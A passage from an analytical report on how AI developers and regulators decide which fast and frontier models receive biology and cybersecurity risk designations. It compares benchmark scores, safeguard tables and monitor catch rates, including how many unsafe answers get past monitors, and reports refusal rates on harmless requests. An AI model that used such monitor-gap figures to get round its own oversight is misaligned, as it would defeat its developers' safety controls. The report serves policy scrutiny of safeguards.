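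The main test had 73 harmless science questions, worded as a beginner would ask them, on subjects from metals to microbiology. Richter counted the numerical details in each answer, such as times, temperatures and volumes, to measure how much practical information each model gave. ChatGPT scored zero on more than half of the questions. Gemini had the highest count on 78 percent of the questions. That comparison left out Muse Spark because Richter had given it only 21 questions.

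These counts are a poor measure of dangerous capability. An explanation can be correct without any numbers or wrong despite having many, and the counts included every repetition of a value. ChatGPT also included pictures in 92 percent of its answers, and Richter found that the pictures were often correct and contained details missing from the text.

Richter suspected that OpenAI's system had removed details from the text after the model wrote it. If so, that would be a clue about which safeguards ran on Auto. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT tended to write short, conversational replies. It also scored zero on a question about the strength of steel, which a biology monitor should not affect, and the monitor that OpenAI had described blocks answers instead of trimming them.

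In a smaller second test, Richter added a hint of harmful intent to 11 questions. According to his notes, ChatGPT's answers to two of them, neither about biology, included some details it should have withheld. He then tested requests for biological weapons only on Gemini. The paper therefore has no results on dangerous biology for either ChatGPT model. Someone with a paid account could have compared Instant and Thinking by selecting each by hand and giving both the same questions.

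## May to December 2026: fast models are treated as High

On May 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant and treated it as High in both biology and cybersecurity. It had not given either designation to a fast model before. In July it gave both to every model in the GPT-5.6 family, including the fastest and cheapest. By late September all three GPT-6 models were High in biology. Their levels differed only in cybersecurity, where one had reached Critical.

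### GPT-5.5 Instant at maximum effort

OpenAI explained its cybersecurity decision more fully than its biology decision. It tested GPT-5.5 Instant at "xhigh", a reasoning-effort setting several steps above the low setting used in deployment. At xhigh, the fast model closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI already treated as High in cybersecurity, so OpenAI treated the fast model as High too.

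The comparison used three tests. On professional-level hacking puzzles and on CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.5 Instant scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking. The third test was the Cyber Range, which had grown to 13 simulated network attacks:

| Model | Scenarios passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 of 13 | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
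| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 of 13 | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 of 13 | 69.2% |

The gap between the two GPT-5.5 models comes from two scenarios. In one, the model has to find a way to communicate with a machine it has just broken into, and in the other it has to evade security software. The pass rates may understate the difference, because a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds. OpenAI called the fast model "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity, mainly because it did poorly on long tasks.

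OpenAI therefore based the designation on the most the model could do, even though ChatGPT users would normally get less. This follows the Preparedness Framework's rule of testing at the highest-capability settings. It also means a designation stays valid when OpenAI changes a model's normal setting, as it did with GPT-5.2 Thinking earlier in the year.

The designation overstates the risk from everyday use, but it is unclear by how much because OpenAI's written findings include no cybersecurity scores at low effort.

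The rule would not have settled the status of gpt-5-main, the fast model from August 2025, because that model did not reason and so had no higher effort setting to test. The rule is more relevant to GPT-5.1 Instant, which could switch reasoning on automatically, but OpenAI published no high-effort results for that model.

### A biology designation without a stated reason

In biology, OpenAI wrote only that it was treating the launch as High and activating the safeguards. It did not link the decision to reasoning effort or to any particular score. The cybersecurity explanation should not be read into the biology decision, and the results do not make the reason obvious:

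| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant's result |
|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the median expert's 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Below the expert consensus of 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Just above the expert consensus of 80% if refusals and partial answers count as correct, below it if they don't |
| TroubleshootingBench | Below the expert threshold of 36.4% and below all the comparison models |

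The virology result is weak evidence for a High designation, since every model OpenAI compared in August 2025 had already beaten that baseline. The tacit knowledge result is the best evidence for one, but the score that passes the baseline is only an upper limit. The TroubleshootingBench result is evidence against a High designation, since the fast model was clearly weaker there.

The Instant models had not improved much on difficult health conversations either. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 22.9 on HealthBench Hard, slightly lower than GPT-5.2 Instant, which OpenAI had not said it was treating as High.

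One possible explanation is that GPT-5.5 Instant was much better at biology than its predecessors, but only when it reasoned for longer. Another is that the earlier Instant models were also near the threshold and OpenAI had become more cautious, as it had between o3 and gpt-5-thinking in 2025. Outsiders can't tell which is right without biology scores for the earlier Instant models.

### How much the fast model needed its monitors

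The designation brought the same kinds of biology safeguards that gpt-5-thinking had in August 2025, including monitors that can interrupt a conversation. OpenAI measured how often GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.5 Thinking answered biology prompts safely. It first tested the models alone. When the scores on its synthetic prompts turned out lower than before, it tested them again with the monitors switched on:

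| Prompts | Thinking alone | Thinking with monitors | Instant alone | Instant with monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from real use | 99.6% | Not given | 98.9% | Not given |
| Synthetic, easier | 98.0% | 99.5% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| Synthetic, hard | 81.3% | 94.9% | 48.1% | 92.3% |

On the hard prompts, the fast model's training failed more often than it worked. Out of 1,000 such prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant would give 519 unsafe answers by itself, and 77 of them would get past the monitors. The monitors therefore stopped about 85 percent:

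(519 − 77) ÷ 519 ≈ 0.85

GPT-5.5 Thinking would give 187 unsafe answers without the monitors and 51 with them. If OpenAI had monitored only the thinking model, the fast model would have given users about ten times as many unsafe answers to these prompts.

These results undermine the assumption that a less capable model needs less protection. GPT-5.5 Instant was worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking at answering questions about laboratory work, but it was much easier to get unsafe answers from. Its low TroubleshootingBench score suggests those answers may have been less useful to an attacker, but OpenAI did not measure that.

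The figures don't apply directly to gpt-5-main, which was trained differently and wasn't tested on these prompts. But they make it more important to know whether a monitor ran on that model.

OpenAI later improved the training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for its August models, the company updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May and again in June, and the share of safe answers to difficult prompts about non-violent illicit activity rose from 95.7 to 98.7 percent. That test does not focus on biology.

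### GPT-5.6: the same level with different safeguards

The GPT-5.6 family has three models. Sol is the most capable, Terra costs less, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High in biology and cybersecurity when it previewed them in June 2026, and it kept those designations for the full release on July 9.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes this as the first time that "smaller and faster members of a model family" had received a High designation. This seems to conflict with the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, published two months earlier. OpenAI may regard the Instant models as a separate line rather than as smaller members of a family. As in 2025, OpenAI's wording makes it somewhat unclear which models a statement covers.

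The biology designation was still a precaution. The models passed OpenAI's "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest High capability without proving it, on three of the four tests:

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Sol, 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | Sol, 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Terra, 84.1% with refusals counted as correct |
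| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Sol, 48.0% |

OpenAI thought two of the tests might have become too easy to distinguish between its newest models, and that further laboratory studies might still change its conclusion. For virology, it had raised the threshold from the average expert's score to near the 80th percentile.

A smaller model is not weaker at everything. Terra beat Sol on the tacit knowledge test, and in August an updated Luna also beat an updated Sol. But the test has only 60 questions, so each answer is worth almost two percentage points and the order could easily be chance.

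Although the three models had the same designation, OpenAI adapted their safeguards to what each could do:

| Safeguard | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-stage monitor on all conversations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activation classifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Action against dangerous accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Activation classifiers look for patterns in a model's internal activity while it is writing. If a pattern suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the response until a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI has to train them separately for each model. For Luna, it relied on classifiers that read the conversation, as it had for GPT-5.5.

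The complete monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the high-risk biology cases in OpenAI's test. OpenAI did not break the figure down by model, so it is unclear how much protection Luna loses without the activation classifiers. Luna's training was as effective as Sol's. Luna gave safe answers to 94.6 percent of the most severe biology prompts and 92.6 percent of the dual-use ones, compared with 94.3 and 91.1 percent for Sol.

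The system card also reports that Luna and Sol each refused only about 1 percent of harmless requests involving advanced biology, compared with 8 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 30 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. This weakens one argument for leaving fast models out, that the safeguards would disrupt too many harmless conversations. The figures cover only refusals by the models themselves, and OpenAI did not publish how often the monitor blocked harmless answers.

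Outside biology testing still concentrated on the strongest model. SecureBio tested only Sol, as it had tested only gpt-5-thinking a year earlier. It concluded that Sol could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, whereas the High threshold concerns novices.

### Choosing effort instead of a model

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of Sol and Luna. Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol, with a slider for how much effort it puts into an answer. Free and Go users got a new default model, which by elimination must be Luna. OpenAI treated both models as High in biology and cybersecurity.

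A Plus subscriber could now get quick and slow answers from the same weights. In August 2025, they usually came from two models, and OpenAI had designated only one of them High. Moving the slider changes how long Sol reasons but doesn't change Sol's designation.

For this release, OpenAI tested the same weights at different settings, measuring capability at maximum effort and safe behavior at the lowest effort in use, where most conversations happen. This approach is cautious if models behave less safely when they reason less, as OpenAI had found with its earlier fast and thinking models. It would miss any unsafe behavior that appears only when a model reasons for a long time.

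The update also left two models with the name GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT's ordinary chats used the August version, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. The same was true of Luna. OpenAI repeated most of its biology tests on the August versions and stated a new finding for them, which suggests that it does not carry a designation over to new weights just because they share a name with the old ones.

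It is less clear how much automatic switching remains. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.5 describes switching from Instant to Thinking. The August card describes a default model for free users and a slider for subscribers, with no router between a fast and a thinking model. ChatGPT may still change models in other situations, such as when a user reaches a usage limit.

According to OpenAI, Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, which inconveniences some legitimate users. ChatGPT and Codex therefore also let people retry a prompt on a less capable model. This only makes sense if the models' capabilities differ enough that a request too risky for Sol may be acceptable for a weaker one, so OpenAI needs to know how dangerous the weaker model is.

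### GPT-6 and the first Critical designation

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is OpenAI's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI explained before the release that a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI had at first written only that it could not rule out this level, but by the release it had concluded that Astra met it.

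GPT-6 Astra was High in biology. OpenAI released two weaker models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22 and treated both as High in biology and cybersecurity, according to an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Release in 2026 | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | High | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July) | High | High |
| Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (August) | High | High |
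| GPT-6 Astra (September) | High | Critical |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September) | High | High |

OpenAI had again given models in the same family different designations, but with much better evidence than in August 2025. On a test of escaping from or breaking through protective software, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, and Sol and Luna against one each. On a test that used recently disclosed flaws, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, Astra scored 31.5 percent, Sol 5.5 percent and Luna zero. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and recommended treating Sol and Luna as below Critical.

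Because of the difference in level, OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved versions, restricted its use inside the company and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It also began monitoring for harmful actions by the model itself whenever customers used Astra with tools. GPT-6 Sol and Luna got the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

In biology, the smaller GPT-6 models were closer to the line than their shared designation suggests:

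| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Each model passed two of the four thresholds, while Astra passed three. Sol missed a third by less than one question, and might have passed it if refusals had counted as correct. Luna was much further from passing a third. In August, OpenAI had applied a "majority rule" to skip a third test for Critical biology capability, because the model had already fallen short on the first two. If the same rule applied to the High tests, Luna would not clearly qualify. OpenAI designated it High anyway, so the precaution now extends to models with fairly weak results.

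OpenAI did not test Luna separately for Critical capability in biology. It inferred that Luna was below Critical because GPT-5.6 Sol was, and Luna had scored lower than Sol on all four High tests. OpenAI had made a similar argument in July, when it extended Sol's result on Critical cyber capability to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and did worse on related tests.

OpenAI could have made this kind of argument for gpt-5-main in August 2025 by showing that it scored well below a stronger model on the relevant tests. The argument works best when the tests measure the ability in question. The High biology tests mostly cover laboratory troubleshooting, whereas the Critical tests cover the design of new biological material, and a model that is better at one isn't always better at the other. GPT-6 Sol, for example, scored slightly higher than Astra on two of the four design tests. This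 didn't affect the result, because both models were far below the Critical thresholds.

The GPT-6 models also received stronger safety training. GPT-6 Luna gave safe answers to 98.5 percent of the most severe biology prompts, up from 94.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. The training also led to more refusals of harmless requests, which rose from about 1 percent to about 4 percent.

OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have kept the biology protections, since SecureBio tested versions of it with full production safeguards. This fits a High designation but does not prove one, because OpenAI has also applied these safeguards to models without stating a designation.

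### A change of practice under the same framework

OpenAI began treating fast models as High without adopting a new rule about what it has to assess. Its system cards from May and August 2026 still link to the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't specifically address products made of several models. The GPT-6 card also uses the same definition of High in biology.

OpenAI changed how it applied the framework. It now states a level for each model in a family, publishes the thresholds next to the scores, and explains when it relies on a stronger model's results. A model's assessment can still cover products built on it. When OpenAI launched "dots", a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, it described them in an appendix to Astra's system card.

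### The August 2025 arguments a year later

OpenAI's later practice best supports designating models by their weights. OpenAI designated GPT-5.5 Instant as High in cybersecurity based on what the model could do at an effort setting far above its normal one, and it assessed the August version of Sol separately from the July version.

The decisions also support the view that a developer that takes a precaution for one model should state its finding about the others. OpenAI was still unsure about biology in 2026, but this time it gave a level for Terra and Luna as well as for Sol. Including fast models also looks less burdensome than it did, because OpenAI could designate Luna High and still give it lighter safeguards.

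The biology designations don't show whether a whole product should have one level, because when every model is High, a rule that covers all of ChatGPT and a rule that covers each model produce the same result. The cybersecurity designations are more informative. If the strongest model determined the level of everything offered alongside it, GPT-6 Sol and Luna would have become Critical along with Astra. OpenAI kept them at High, so it still assesses models individually when it has evidence of a large gap between them.

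The published biology tests score each model separately, so they still don't show whether a user could get more dangerous help by switching between models than by using the best one alone. It also remains unclear whether gpt-5-main had reached High in August 2025. The 2026 designation is not evidence that it had, because GPT-5.5 Instant, unlike gpt-5-main, could reason at length when OpenAI allowed it to.

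## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the law chose what to assess, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, three months before GPT-5, Anthropic also gave two models in the same release different safety levels. It released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards, ASL-3, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with its baseline safeguards, ASL-2. Anthropic acted out of precaution, as OpenAI did in August, but it published a finding for the weaker model as well.

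### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

A model needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. This is close to OpenAI's High threshold, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, had a clearer rule about uncertainty. Once a model required full testing, Anthropic had to act as though it had crossed the threshold unless the company could show that it was far enough below.

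Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, according to its *System Card* (2025) for the two models. Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses, and its behavior worried the experts who tried to misuse it. Several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Sonnet 4 had improved too, but not enough to need ASL-3.

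Anthropic wrote in the system card that Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below" the level of concern. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) makes the stronger claim that they "did not approach" that level, meaning they were below it by some margin. OpenAI made neither claim about gpt-5-main.

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 can answer quickly or use "extended thinking", which users turn on or off. Anthropic tested both modes where possible, on several versions of each model, including helpful-only ones, and gave its decision-makers the scores that any version had achieved. Opus 4's higher level and Sonnet 4's lower level therefore applied whether extended thinking was on or off. OpenAI likewise applied its High designation to gpt-5-thinking at every effort setting.

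Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 responded harmlessly to clearly harmful requests slightly less often in standard mode than with extended thinking. Without the ASL-3 safeguards, the rates for Opus 4 were 97.9 percent in standard mode and 98.9 percent with extended thinking. For Sonnet 4, they were 98.6 and 99.4 percent. When Anthropic reran the biology prompts on Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

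Those safeguards included real-time classifiers that scanned users' messages and the model's answers, at first only for material related to biological weapons. Anthropic had decided to use the safeguards on its "next, most advanced model" before it knew whether they were necessary, because it wanted to be ready and to start improving them. It wrote in its announcement that it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

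OpenAI also said it designated gpt-5-thinking as High mainly to be prepared. But Anthropic separately justified the lower level for its weaker model, Sonnet 4, by testing it and publishing its conclusion.

### Anthropic's later small models

Anthropic soon moved its mid-sized Sonnet line up to ASL-3, releasing Sonnet 4.5 under that standard by October 2025 and Sonnet 4.6 later. Its small, fast model, Claude Haiku 4.5, stayed at ASL-2.

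Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 shows how a developer can rule out a higher level without repeating every test. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no human trials or expert red-teaming, and reported results from the version that scored highest on most of them. It compared Haiku 4.5 mainly with Sonnet 4, which it had already placed at ASL-2:

| Biology test (scores out of 1) | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
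|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Anthropic counted Haiku 4.5 as clearly weaker on three of its five ASL-3 evaluations. The exceptions were the first long virology task and a test of evading DNA screening. On the hardest part of the screening test, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50, higher than the 0.42 of Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model. Anthropic noted that Haiku 4.5 did not pass that part reliably, and judged that the results as a whole were enough to rule out ASL-3.

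This conclusion is reasonable but open to dispute, since it depends on how much weight the two exceptions deserve. Outsiders can at least challenge it because Anthropic published the scores. They have no comparable scores for gpt-5-main, although a similar set of automated tests would have taken far less work than the full assessment of gpt-5-thinking.

Anthropic treats its small models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in September and October 2026, as having reached CB-1, according to its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). CB-1 is similar to the threshold that had required ASL-3 safeguards, but it covers only known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic assigned Haiku 5.5 this level after running only automated tests. On four of them, Haiku 5.5 scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher, but lower than Opus 5.

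For the next level, CB-2, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic compared Haiku 5.5 with three larger, stronger models that had not reached that level. It estimated that Haiku 5.5 was much less capable than those models and concluded that it had not reached CB-2 either. The comparison was imperfect because Haiku 5.5 beat two larger models at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences.

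Anthropic also varied the safeguards within a level. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 is at CB-1 too, but its broader safeguards restrict some biology research that could be used for good or harm. OpenAI had made a similar choice in July, when it designated all three GPT-5.6 models High but gave the smallest fewer safeguards.

### Would Anthropic's policy have covered gpt-5-main?

Anthropic tested its models more thoroughly than its written policy required. Under the 2025 version, a model needed full testing only if it was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model. This meant an improvement equivalent to at least four times the effective training compute, or six months of accumulated advances in fine-tuning and similar methods. Other models needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy asked for it.

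If OpenAI had followed this rule in August 2025, gpt-5-main might not have needed full testing. OpenAI had put o3 through its own procedure in April, less than six months earlier, and gpt-5-main scored lower than o3 on the general tests that OpenAI published. The rule works well for detecting progress past a model known to be safe, but less well for a weaker model released next to one that may already have crossed the threshold, because the weaker model could have crossed it too.

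Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, closes part of this gap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers all its publicly released models. It can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. A company following this rule would have to cover gpt-5-main, but could analyze it together with gpt-5-thinking. The analysis might also come months after the release, since Anthropic promises an earlier one only for a public model that is "significantly more capable" than all those it has already analyzed.

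### Google DeepMind's reliance on its larger models

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, mainly tests its strongest Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. In its model cards for smaller or faster models, such as Flash, it relies on the larger model's results. If Gemini 2.5 Pro is below a threshold, the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash should be below it too.

OpenAI could not have applied this argument to gpt-5-main by using gpt-5-thinking as the larger model, because it was treating gpt-5-thinking as High. It would have needed a different reference model or tests of gpt-5-main itself, like those Anthropic ran on Haiku 4.5.

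Google DeepMind took more care with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a setting that increased reasoning, which it released on August 1, 2025. Deep Think explores several lines of thought in parallel, much like gpt-5-thinking-pro. Google DeepMind gave it a separate model card and reported that it had enough technical knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to reach an early-warning level, which is below the danger threshold and is meant to prompt further study and precautions. OpenAI did not describe a separate biology result for gpt-5-thinking-pro.

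### What counts as a model in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems companies build by adding other components, such as a user interface. On this reading, ChatGPT is a system, its router is one of the components, and the strictest duties apply to the underlying models. Those duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The rules for new general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

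The Act does not specify when two versions count as one model, but the European Commission addressed this in guidelines published in July 2025. Under those guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from huge amounts of data. Any further development by the same company counts as part of the same model.

Under the guidelines, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking are a single model if they came from one pre-training run, even though OpenAI trained only gpt-5-thinking to reason at length, and two models if they came from different runs. OpenAI has not disclosed which is the case. Their shared knowledge cutoff is consistent with a single run but doesn't prove it.

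Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This test does not determine whether OpenAI's own fast and thinking versions are separate models, because it applies to modifications by other companies.

The differences between GPT-5's thinking and fast models would still matter if the two were treated as one model. OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including biological ones. The Code allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences, including in its safeguards,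 that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

gpt-5-main might well have met the condition about benchmarks if OpenAI had compared it with gpt-5-thinking. The condition about safeguards is harder, because OpenAI never clearly stated that gpt-5-thinking's monitor also covered gpt-5-main. A weaker model without a monitor may or may not be safer than a stronger model with one. The Code has no formula for weighing the two, so OpenAI would have had to make that case with evidence.

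### What counts as a new version in California

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on January 1, 2026, so it did not apply to GPT-5's launch. Its definitions are still a useful test, and they apply to later fast models.

The law covers "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

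This way of counting could separate a fast model from a thinking model even if both started from the same base. Suppose the base took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the fast version another 0.05 × 10²⁶ and the thinking version another 0.2 × 10²⁶:

Fast: 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95

Thinking: 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1

Only the thinking version would be a frontier model. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones for GPT-5. The EU guidelines would treat both versions as one model.

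Even if both versions are above the limit, the law doesn't settle whether the fast one needs its own report, because it doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in their own safety policies how they decide whether a model has been substantially modified. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 with a system card that had no section on the Preparedness Framework. Whether the law required more depends on the model's training compute and on whether it was new or substantially modified.

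### When software picks the model

The main practical difference between the Claude release of May 2025 and GPT-5 is who chooses the model that answers a question, and none of these definitions depends on that. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were separately named models, and a Sonnet 4 user who wanted more reasoning could turn on extended thinking without changing models or safety levels. In ChatGPT, a request for more reasoning could move the user from gpt-5-main, which had no stated designation, to gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI treated as High.

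Separate levels are also easier to check when users choose the model, because someone who gets a dangerous answer from Sonnet 4 can look up that model's level. With a router, outsiders depend on the company to state a finding for every model the router can select.

Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to switch users automatically and temporarily to "a less-capable model in a particular domain", such as biology, if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately. This works as a safeguard only if the company has already established that the weaker model is below the threshold. OpenAI had published no such finding about the weaker model behind GPT-5's router.

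When users choose the model themselves, there is still a risk that someone will combine two models by copying an answer from Opus 4 into a conversation with Sonnet 4. But the user has to do that deliberately, whereas ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of an ordinary conversation without the user noticing.
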